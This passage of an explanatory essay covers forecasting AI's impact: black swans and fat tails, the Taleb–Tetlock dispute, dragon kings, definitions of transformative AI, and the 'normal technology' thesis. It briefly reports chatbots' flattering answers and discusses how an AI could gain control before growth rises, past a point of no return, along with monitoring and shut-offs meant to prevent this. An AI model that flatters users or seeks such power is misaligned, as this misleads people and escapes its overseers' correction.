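The first term treats every such outcome as if it equaled the threshold, and the second adds the overshoot. In the Pareto example with K = 1,000, the first term is 0.33 and the second is 2.07. A forecaster who knew the exact probability but valued the event at its threshold would underestimate the expected damage by a factor of seven. For the very tall men, the same shortcut would cause an error of less than 1%.

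Taleb had worked on this distinction with Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who studies forecasting. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) calls yes-or-no predictions "binaries" and open-ended exposures "vanilla", a term from options trading. They write that binaries are largely immune to black swans, that most real exposures are vanilla, and that hedging one with the other can be disastrous. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives their example of the First World War. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but virtually nobody foresaw twenty million deaths or the even deadlier war that followed.

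### The dispute with Tetlock

The two men later fell out over what this implies for forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events and organisers score the answers. Tetlock's research team had won a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, partly by identifying unusually accurate people, whom he calls superforecasters. In the 2020 paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it presented success on yes-or-no questions as if it were a way to assess extreme risks.

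Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the programme never had that aim. The sponsors wanted better probabilities from intelligence analysts, and chose questions about events that would be settled soon and had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. On more than 400 questions over four years, the team's scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

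Tetlock and his co-authors also proposed a division of labour between forecasters and policymakers. Raising the alarm more readily catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms. Better forecasters produce fewer false alarms for the same share of threats caught. On curves roughly matched to the tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats sound the alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. How readily to raise the alarm is a value judgement, which Tetlock and his co-authors leave to policymakers. On this view, Taleb's warnings about ruin are reasons to raise it early.

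The same curves also show a limit to forecasting skill that supports Taleb's position. To catch 99% of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 90% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 96%. Skill therefore helps least when the aim is to miss almost no threats. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how fast.

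Their best counter-argument is that being cautious also requires estimating probabilities. If people had no way to dismiss far-fetched claims, anyone with a frightening enough scenario could block a new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

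Taleb and colleagues rejected the offer. They read the 2013 paper as denying that the two approaches complement each other when tails are fat, and Taleb gave this as his reason for refusing to join the tournaments. They doubted that changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. More fundamentally, they held that skill at predicting P_K provides no information about G_K. They noted that when a distribution becomes more skewed, values above the threshold can become rarer while their total impact grows.

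G_K equals P_K multiplied by the average size of the outcomes above the threshold, so "no information" is too strong. If that size stays the same, a tenfold rise in the probability means a tenfold rise in the expected harm, which is why the president should care. But Taleb is right that a good record on yes-or-no questions is not evidence of skill at judging the size of outcomes. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that extreme risks call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. Forecasters could approximate this by estimating the chance of more than a million deaths, more than ten million, and so on up to the whole population, but they would have no track record on the questions about the largest death tolls.

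### Whether AI can be a black swan

Taleb's first condition, that a black swan be unexpected, depends on the observer. The singularity could therefore be a black swan for some people even though Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and the leaders of AI companies now publicly announce one form or another of the singularity. Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that a black swan for the turkey is a white swan for the butcher, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised the victims but not the terrorists. In a note to the prologue of *On the Plumage of Birds*, he calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe mistake readers make about his idea.

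Whether AI is a black swan therefore depends on the observer. A new model may be routine for the researchers who trained it but a black swan for a translation agency that loses its customers.

The event also needs specifying. "Transformative AI will arrive" is, like "a war will break out", a yes-or-no statement that leaves the size of the consequences open. People in 2026 could be right that it will arrive and still be as wrong about what follows as the few who foresaw a war in 1914. Taleb also counts expected events that fail to happen as black swans, so a long halt in AI progress would be one for investors who have put money on it continuing.

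Taleb also claims that almost no important technology came from design and planning. The history of AI only partly supports this. Researchers had been deliberately trying to build thinking machines since the 1950s, but even people who expected AI to succeed eventually did not foresee how fast machine learning would advance, as Chalmers's pessimism about algorithms in 2010 shows.

### Grey swans, gray rhinos and dragon kings

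Not every shock is a black swan, and writers on risk have named several other kinds.

| Term | Kind of event | Who could see it coming | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black swan | Extreme, and outside the observer's expectations | Perhaps others, but not this observer | A type of harm that nobody has described |
| Grey swan | Extreme and rare, but consistent with a fat-tailed model | Anyone who uses such a model | A fall in AI shares far larger than any so far |
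| Gray rhino | Probable and damaging, but neglected | Almost everyone | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Dragon king | Extreme, and driven by a self-amplifying mechanism | Someone who tracks the symptoms | An intelligence explosion |

Taleb himself coined the term "grey swan", and whether an event is one also depends on the observer. A crash can be a grey swan to someone who assumes a power law but a black swan to someone who assumes a bell curve. Tetlock and colleagues prefer a continuous scale from white to black. They place COVID-19 nearer the white end because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier.

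The policy analyst Michele Wucker introduced the term "gray rhino" in a 2016 book of that name for a large, obvious danger that people see but do not act on. Better forecasts alone would not help with such dangers. The physicist and risk researcher Didier Sornette has documented many such cases. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) describes his study with Dmitry Chernov of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, in which organisations had repeatedly suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that cold increased the damage to its seals, but managers ignored the trend and launched at 2 °C.

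Sornette's concept of the dragon king directly challenges Taleb. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some of the largest events do not belong to the same distribution as the rest and come from a separate mechanism, often as a system nears a tipping point. If event sizes instead followed a single power law, a great earthquake would be a small one that did not stop growing, and nothing would distinguish it in advance. Sornette reports examples of dragon kings in six kinds of data, including city sizes, epileptic seizures and financial losses. *Prediction* (2010) explains that the name combines a dragon, which belongs to a different animal kingdom, with a king, whose fortune can lie beyond the Pareto distribution of his subjects' wealth.

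A separate mechanism may produce warning signs. Sornette writes that near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from shocks, its parts move more closely together and its fluctuations grow. He compares prediction to medical diagnosis, where a doctor recognises the symptoms without knowing what day the patient will fall ill. In 2005 his group posted a warning about American house prices, which peaked the next year.

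That success is evidence against the view that crashes are always unforeseeable, but it is unclear how strong. Sornette's essay lists correct warnings but not the number of false alarms. The symptoms also differ from case to case. Fluctuations are supposed to grow before a tipping point, yet he finds that volatility was often stable or falling before the great financial crashes. If growing, stable and falling volatility can all count as symptoms, the diagnosis is easier to confirm but less useful.

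Of the four terms, the dragon king is closest to Good's idea, since an intelligence explosion would be a process that amplifies itself. If Sornette is right about such processes, people could look for warning signs, such as ever shorter intervals between equal improvements in AI. Under Taleb's account, they should not count on seeing any.

### What Taleb says about AI

Taleb's best-known remarks about AI concern the stock market. On 27 January 2025, investors sold shares in American technology companies in response to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company. Taleb told Bloomberg that this was the beginning of an adjustment to reality and that a fall two or three times as large was possible.

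For anyone who assumes fat tails, the fall in Nvidia's shares was at most a grey swan. Engineers were less surprised than investors, because DeepSeek had published the low training cost of an earlier model the month before. The shares recovered within months. This doesn't contradict Taleb, who was describing how large a fall could be, not how long it would last.

In February 2026 he warned that investors were underestimating the risk of bankruptcies among software firms as AI disrupted the industry. His papers list an affiliation with Universa Investments, whose strategy makes money when markets crash, so he is not a disinterested observer.

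Both warnings are about markets and do not forecast what AI will be able to do. AI shares can collapse because the technology disappoints or because it improves in a way that hurts the current leaders, as investors feared in January 2025. Software firms would be in danger because AI worked well. Someone could therefore accept everything Taleb says about these markets and still expect either a singularity or decades of gradual change.

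### Can the idea be refuted?

One objection to the black swan concept is that nothing could count against it. An event that surprises everyone seems to confirm it, and an event that somebody foresaw was not a black swan for that person. This is true of the definition, but definitions are not supposed to be refutable. "Black swan" sorts events by what an observer expects, much as "weed" sorts plants by what a gardener wants, though people can misuse either term.

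Evidence can refute some of the claims Taleb makes with the word, such as the claim that a particular quantity has a fat tail. If accidents followed the Pareto distribution above, a record of 1,000 accidents should include about 69 with damage above 10 and about five with damage above 100. A record with none above 10 would rule that distribution out. One enormous value can be enough to reject a bell curve, but the absence of enormous values is only weak evidence against a fat tail, since 72% of 1,000-accident records from this Pareto distribution would contain nothing above 1,000. Sornette's theory offers another test. If his group published every warning in advance and few were false alarms, that would be strong evidence against the claim that great crashes come without warning.

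Taleb's broadest claims are harder to check. He writes that a small number of black swans explain almost everything in the world, but gives no way to count them or measure how much they explain. He also expects the future to become less and less predictable. Researchers could test that by asking forecasters similar questions every year and checking whether their accuracy fell.

Successful warnings complicate any such test. Taleb imagines a law that forced airlines to lock their cockpit doors from 10 September 2001. It would have prevented the next day's attacks, but the public would have thought it a waste of money. A forecast of an AI disaster could also look foolish if companies or governments acted on it in time.

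The prediction that AI "will produce a black swan" is the least testable of all, because any large surprise would fulfil it and it has no deadline. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to state what a particular group expects by a certain date and how large a departure from that expectation would count as a black swan.

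## Transformative AI, defined by its effects

Whether AI is transformative depends only on how much it changes the world, whereas whether an event is a black swan depends on what an observer expected. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016, when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. It rates a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested starting from the most significant developments in history and asking whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but thought AI might lead to changes comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

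His short definition of transformative AI is therefore AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either of those. Because this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer version, which AI satisfies by meeting any one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
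- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The longer definition is partly about what AI can do. If AI could do most jobs but governments kept it out of workplaces, it would meet that definition's condition about jobs without causing any transition. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

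The term was meant to be broader than the alternatives. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence goes well beyond that, but AI could be transformative without being either. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could greatly speed up science while being useless at most other things. The definition doesn't require AI to be conscious either. This breadth mattered to Karnofsky's forecast because an outcome that can happen in many ways is more likely than one that depends on copying the whole human mind. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, though he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about the date.

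*What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They took it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is a much smaller change. To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later "industrial revolutions" that brought electricity and computers. An invention as important as electricity would therefore fall well short of the definition.

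### Three levels of change

The term "transformative AI" now also has a weaker meaning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four earlier definitions and found them all ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what would count as radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed that a transformative change must at least be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available at the time. Electricity is an example, because giving it up today would disrupt health care and trade and probably kill a great many people.

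Irreversible changes differ in breadth, the number of areas of life that change, and in extremity, the size of the change relative to its period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these two dimensions to define three levels of transformative AI.

| Level | Change that AI could bring | Historical examples | Possible routes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
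| Transformative | Irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate in ordinary language, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks, or much of science |

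Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI belongs in the bottom row. Two people can therefore agree that "transformative AI" is coming even though one expects a change comparable to electricity and the other expects one comparable to the industrial revolution.

The middle level corresponds to what economists call a general-purpose technology. It starts out with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses, wide adoption and many spillovers (effects beyond the place where people first used it). Electricity, for example, made both the light bulb and the telephone possible. Nuclear weapons permanently changed relations between the great powers, but they have too few uses to qualify. People must improve a general-purpose technology and invent other things to go with it before it raises productivity, so it can be in wide use long before measured productivity rises, and this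 delay is common.

The industrial revolution was larger than any one general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe five waves of change since 1770, from steam power to computers and the internet, and find no consensus that a single technology has ever caused radical change by itself. AI might, because it is a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. They also warn that the levels of transformation may not arrive in order. Steam power led to a much broader transformation, but nuclear weapons did not, and radical change from AI could come without a milder stage first as a warning.

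The lowest level is the least well defined, because it sets no minimum for how much the affected domain matters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of a locked-in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have used for nearly 140 years even though better layouts exist. That change is irreversible in practice, but few people would call it transformative.

### Turning the definition into a number

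A forecast needs a threshold that people can check. The most influential one for transformative AI came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her reasoning, as quoted by the forecasting website Metaculus, was that world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration from today's rate of 2–3% would mean growth of 20–30% a year. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

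This is one reading of the historical comparison, and it depends on using a ratio. The same figures show growth rising by 0.9 percentage points. Adding that to 3% gives 3.9%, which many finance ministers would hope for in an ordinary boom.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have chosen a threshold in between. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, they focus on total factor productivity, the part of output that larger amounts of labour and capital do not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold is productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate. If that rate is 1% a year, productivity would have to grow by 3% to 5% a year. An economy growing at 3% would then grow at 5% to 7%, assuming labour and capital contributed as before. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far below Cotra's threshold.

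The choice of threshold can change a forecast more than any new evidence about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, followed by a survey. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median answers.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
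| Tournament: world output in some year is more than 15% above any earlier year, by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| Survey: AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Survey: "transformative AI", defined as the same 15% rise in output, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Survey: the 15% rise without the label, by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The typical superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 75% and the chance of 15% economic growth by then at 3%. These answers are consistent if AGI need not make the economy grow that fast. Either figure could therefore be reported as the chance of "advanced AI" by 2100, depending on how the term is defined.

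The survey answers contradict each other. The experts gave a 16% probability by 2070 when the question mentioned transformative AI, but 10% by 2100 when it mentioned only output. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. The term "transformative AI" may have prompted the experts to imagine a world in which AI had succeeded. They may also have answered hastily, since the survey, unlike the tournament, offered no reward for accuracy.

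Metaculus forecasts show a similar gap. In mid-2025 the median answer to *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037, while the median date for world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% was October 2050. By November 2025 the second date had moved to January 2055. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. But forecasters also doubted the link between AI and growth when asked about it directly. Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* asked whether growth of 30% would follow within fifteen years of human-level AI, and the median answer was a 57% chance.

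When forecasters use the same threshold, it becomes clear how much they disagree about the date. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, all three estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Cotra's own forecast, from a 2020 draft report, had a median of about 2050. According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She used comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, then estimated when somebody would be able to afford it. Although the definition was chosen because it was neutral about mechanism, the forecast relied heavily on one mechanism, the training of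 large neural networks. This is hard to avoid, because forecasters can't extrapolate an effect that has not begun.

In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040, partly because of new evidence about AI and partly because she now thought a smaller system could be transformative. She had originally pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She came to think that automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest.

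Cotra has also underestimated AI's software skills in her more recent forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that by February, the predictions she had made in January for all of 2026 already felt much too conservative. This is good evidence that AI's abilities are advancing faster than she expected, but weaker evidence about when output will accelerate.

Some forecasters now use a milestone in AI's abilities instead. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the milestone is an "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, who works on the project, moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such a milestone can give earlier notice than a growth figure, but it doesn't measure how much the world will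 change as a result.

### Strengths and objections

Defining AI by its effects is useful to people who have to prepare for those effects. For example, a finance ministry planning for the loss of half its income-tax base does not need to know whether one general system or a thousand specialised ones will replace the workers. LawAI concludes that definitions based on social impacts or capabilities usually work better for regulators than those based on a system's technical form.

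Writing the term into law would be riskier. LawAI notes that courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary sense. The ordinary sense of "transformative" is very loose; by 2018 the White House was already saying that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". *Beyond the AI Hype*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, found the term used for anything from the effects AI already has on some industries to a new industrial revolution, and chose a fairly broad sense. A statute about "transformative AI" could cover a chatbot that reorganises a call centre. The three levels would help if people said which one they meant.

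A more serious difficulty is that a transformation may become unavoidable long before it shows up in the statistics. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened. By the figures Cotra uses, world growth did not reach 1% until about 1850. On these dates, a government that waited for the statistics would have learned of the transformation some forty years after it became all but unavoidable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deal with this by defining each level by AI's potential to cause a change. This allows people to classify a technology in advance, but they must then argue about its potential instead of looking up a growth rate.

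Growth figures can also miss the harm that matters most. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that planners should care about the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that it could easily come before output accelerates. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, while gaining political or military control might require much less. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price.

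Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on much the same path as in antiquity. For the people they conquered, the decisive change had already happened. He calls the analogy far from perfect and accepts that growth might come first, but the example shows that an enormous transfer of power need not appear in world output. The objection applies to growth thresholds but not to Karnofsky's original definition, which explicitly includes surveillance and weapons.

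Output may also be a poor measure of the benefits. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out, including free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, points out that economists designed GDP around people. It is unclear how to apply GDP to an economy in which machines produce mainly for other machines.

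Precise thresholds also have problems. If AI could do 98.9% of remote jobs, and people kept the rest for legal or personal reasons, the 99% threshold would never be met. *Broad Timelines* makes this point in a reply to a reader, and adds that the easiest thing to measure may not be the best thing to forecast. A sensible compromise is to forecast several thresholds together, including at least one for abilities, one for output and one for the loss of human control.

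### AI in late 2026

AI has very probably reached the lowest of the three levels. It has changed how programmers and mathematicians work, and no government could reverse this, since people around the world hold copies of capable models. Surveillance is a less certain case. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing technology could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but that whether it did would depend more on politics than on further technical progress.

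The middle level is harder to judge. AI has the potential to reach it, and language models, one of the two routes that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested, have spread very quickly. The Centre for Future Generations reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, put its own weekly users at 1.2 billion. But wide use is only part of the definition, and the main indicator, a pervasive rise in productivity, is not yet obvious in world output. Someone who compares AI to electricity will expect such a delay, while a sceptic can reply that output would look the same at this stage if the rise were never going to come.

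AI has not yet had radically transformative effects. World output is growing nowhere near 15% a year, let alone 30%. AI also does not clearly meet any of Karnofsky's detailed conditions. It cannot do most of the world's jobs, many of which are physical. It comes closest on scientific research, where it has solved long-standing mathematical problems. But in the FrontierML tests, a human researcher still beat the best AI when both had the same budget, and people still decide which systems to train.

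The dispute is about whether AI will go beyond the middle level. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, which puts it at that level. Someone can therefore consistently call AI both a normal technology and a transformative one in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. Clark expects a billion virtual scientists, which would probably take AI to the highest level. Low growth in 2026 does not settle the dispute, because growth was also low in 1810, during the Industrial Revolution.

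## AI as a normal technology

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the word "normal" to electricity and the internet, so it does not mean minor. Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in a keynote lecture in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He and Kapoor have in mind the kind of industrial revolution that barely shows in the growth figures for decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

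Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and that its large effects will take decades. They also argue that people should treat AI as a tool, and can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. "AI as Normal Technology" presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, where the early transfer of power that worries Kokotajlo might take place.

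A normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that nobody could have worked out the social effects of cars and social media from the technology alone. Similarly, AI companions and the harm done by chatbots' flattering answers surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but they thought it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

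### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. A better model changes the economy only after several steps, each of which takes time. Narayanan divides this process into four stages in his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
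|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | AI that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms must reorganise, and laws and norms must change |

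Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other stages would still take time. The thesis is therefore not supported by a weak model or undermined by a breakthrough. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told their new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it.

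At the product stage, Narayanan and Kapoor compare games with driving. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive.

Customers need a product to work nearly every time, which is much harder to achieve than a single successful demonstration. If an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot correct its errors, it will complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it must get about 99.9% of the steps right, a tenfold reduction in errors.

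Products also need the tacit, unwritten knowledge that makes up much of what an organisation's staff know, such as which rules they bend and which customers need a telephone call. AI developers may have to acquire it sector by sector, or even firm by firm, and privacy concerns limit how much of it firms will share. New knowledge can take even longer to acquire. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not allow such experiments to multiply rapidly for the sake of AI.

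When mistakes are dangerous, adoption slows further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old.

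Even when the risks are low, people may hardly use a technology available to them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day, according to the guide. The hardest stage, adaptation, comes after people start using a technology.

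### The electrification of factories

The main historical case for slow adaptation comes from the economist Paul David, who studied how American factories adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity.

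Electricity made factories more productive once every machine had its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Newport writes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that giving each machine a motor was, with hindsight, the obvious way to use electricity, yet it took decades to catch on. Owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Although electric power was widespread, it did not show up in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

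Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If a technology makes 5% of an economy 50% more productive, total output rises by only 2.5%.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals resembles the factory owner who kept the shafts. The comparison is weaker on timing. A factory owner often needed a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, and had good reason to wait until the old one wore out, whereas an insurance office can redesign how it handles claims without a new building. Office work could therefore adapt to AI considerably faster if much of the forty-year delay was due to buildings and machinery, but the comparison holds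 up well if most of it was due to the time people needed to discover better ways of working. We cannot tell from David's case alone which mattered more.

### Why high scores may change little

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that benchmark scores predict economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to test because good lawyers can disagree about strategy, yet automating it would change the profession far more. In general, they argue, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles skilled professional work. They would rather build products that use AI and test them with professionals in realistic conditions.

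In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasts now show the profession growing for decades. To explain this, Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so AI could match a worker at every task on a list and still not replace the worker.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people using AI, not with people working unaided. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they think ordinary engineering controls, such as restricted access,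 monitoring and automatic shut-offs, can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power. People who fear superintelligence doubt this and put more effort into giving AI the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view leads them to predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A computer's speed is decisive in chess, but they argue that chance limits performance in forecasting and persuasion, and that skilled people are already close to that limit.

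"AI as Normal Technology" still predicts that work will change greatly. As AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. More and more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they have done it.

### Objections and replies

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the blogger argues that slow adoption may only show that institutions are slow. Electricity may also be the wrong comparison, however gradually AI spreads, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues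 that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do.

The guide had already answered the complaint about the name by saying that it does not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Its claim is about the chain of causes between a capability and its effects, and it calls this claim so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. That answers the complaint, but almost nobody denies that AI must be used to have effects. The disputed claim is that the stages between capability and effects will take decades, and the chain of causes does not establish that by itself.

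The blogger oliviahelens also criticizes the comparison between AI and people using AI, calling its conclusion true by construction. Every improvement in AI also helps the people using it, so AI alone can hardly ever outperform them. In chess, humans had stopped adding anything to the computer by about 2013, though the former world champion Garry Kasparov maintained until at least 2017 that a human with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess result and attribute it to speed. The blogger replies that people were not held back by speed in proving theorems or in predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

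Recent results in mathematics have strengthened this objection. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a single week in November 2026 when an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. Chess is no longer a rare exception. AI may do well in both chess and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, which gives AI a clear signal to learn from. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be stronger for work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

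Their two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, are still open. The blogger cites the Forecasting Research Institute's findings that language models forecast better than the median member of the public, trail superforecasters by about 20%, and should match them by mid-2027 on current trends. Models would have to clearly outperform superforecasters to refute the forecasting prediction. The evidence on persuasion is less relevant. In one experiment, GPT-4 with personal details about its opponents won most of its debates against people, but changing one's mind in a debate is harmless, and the prediction is about persuading people to harm themselves.

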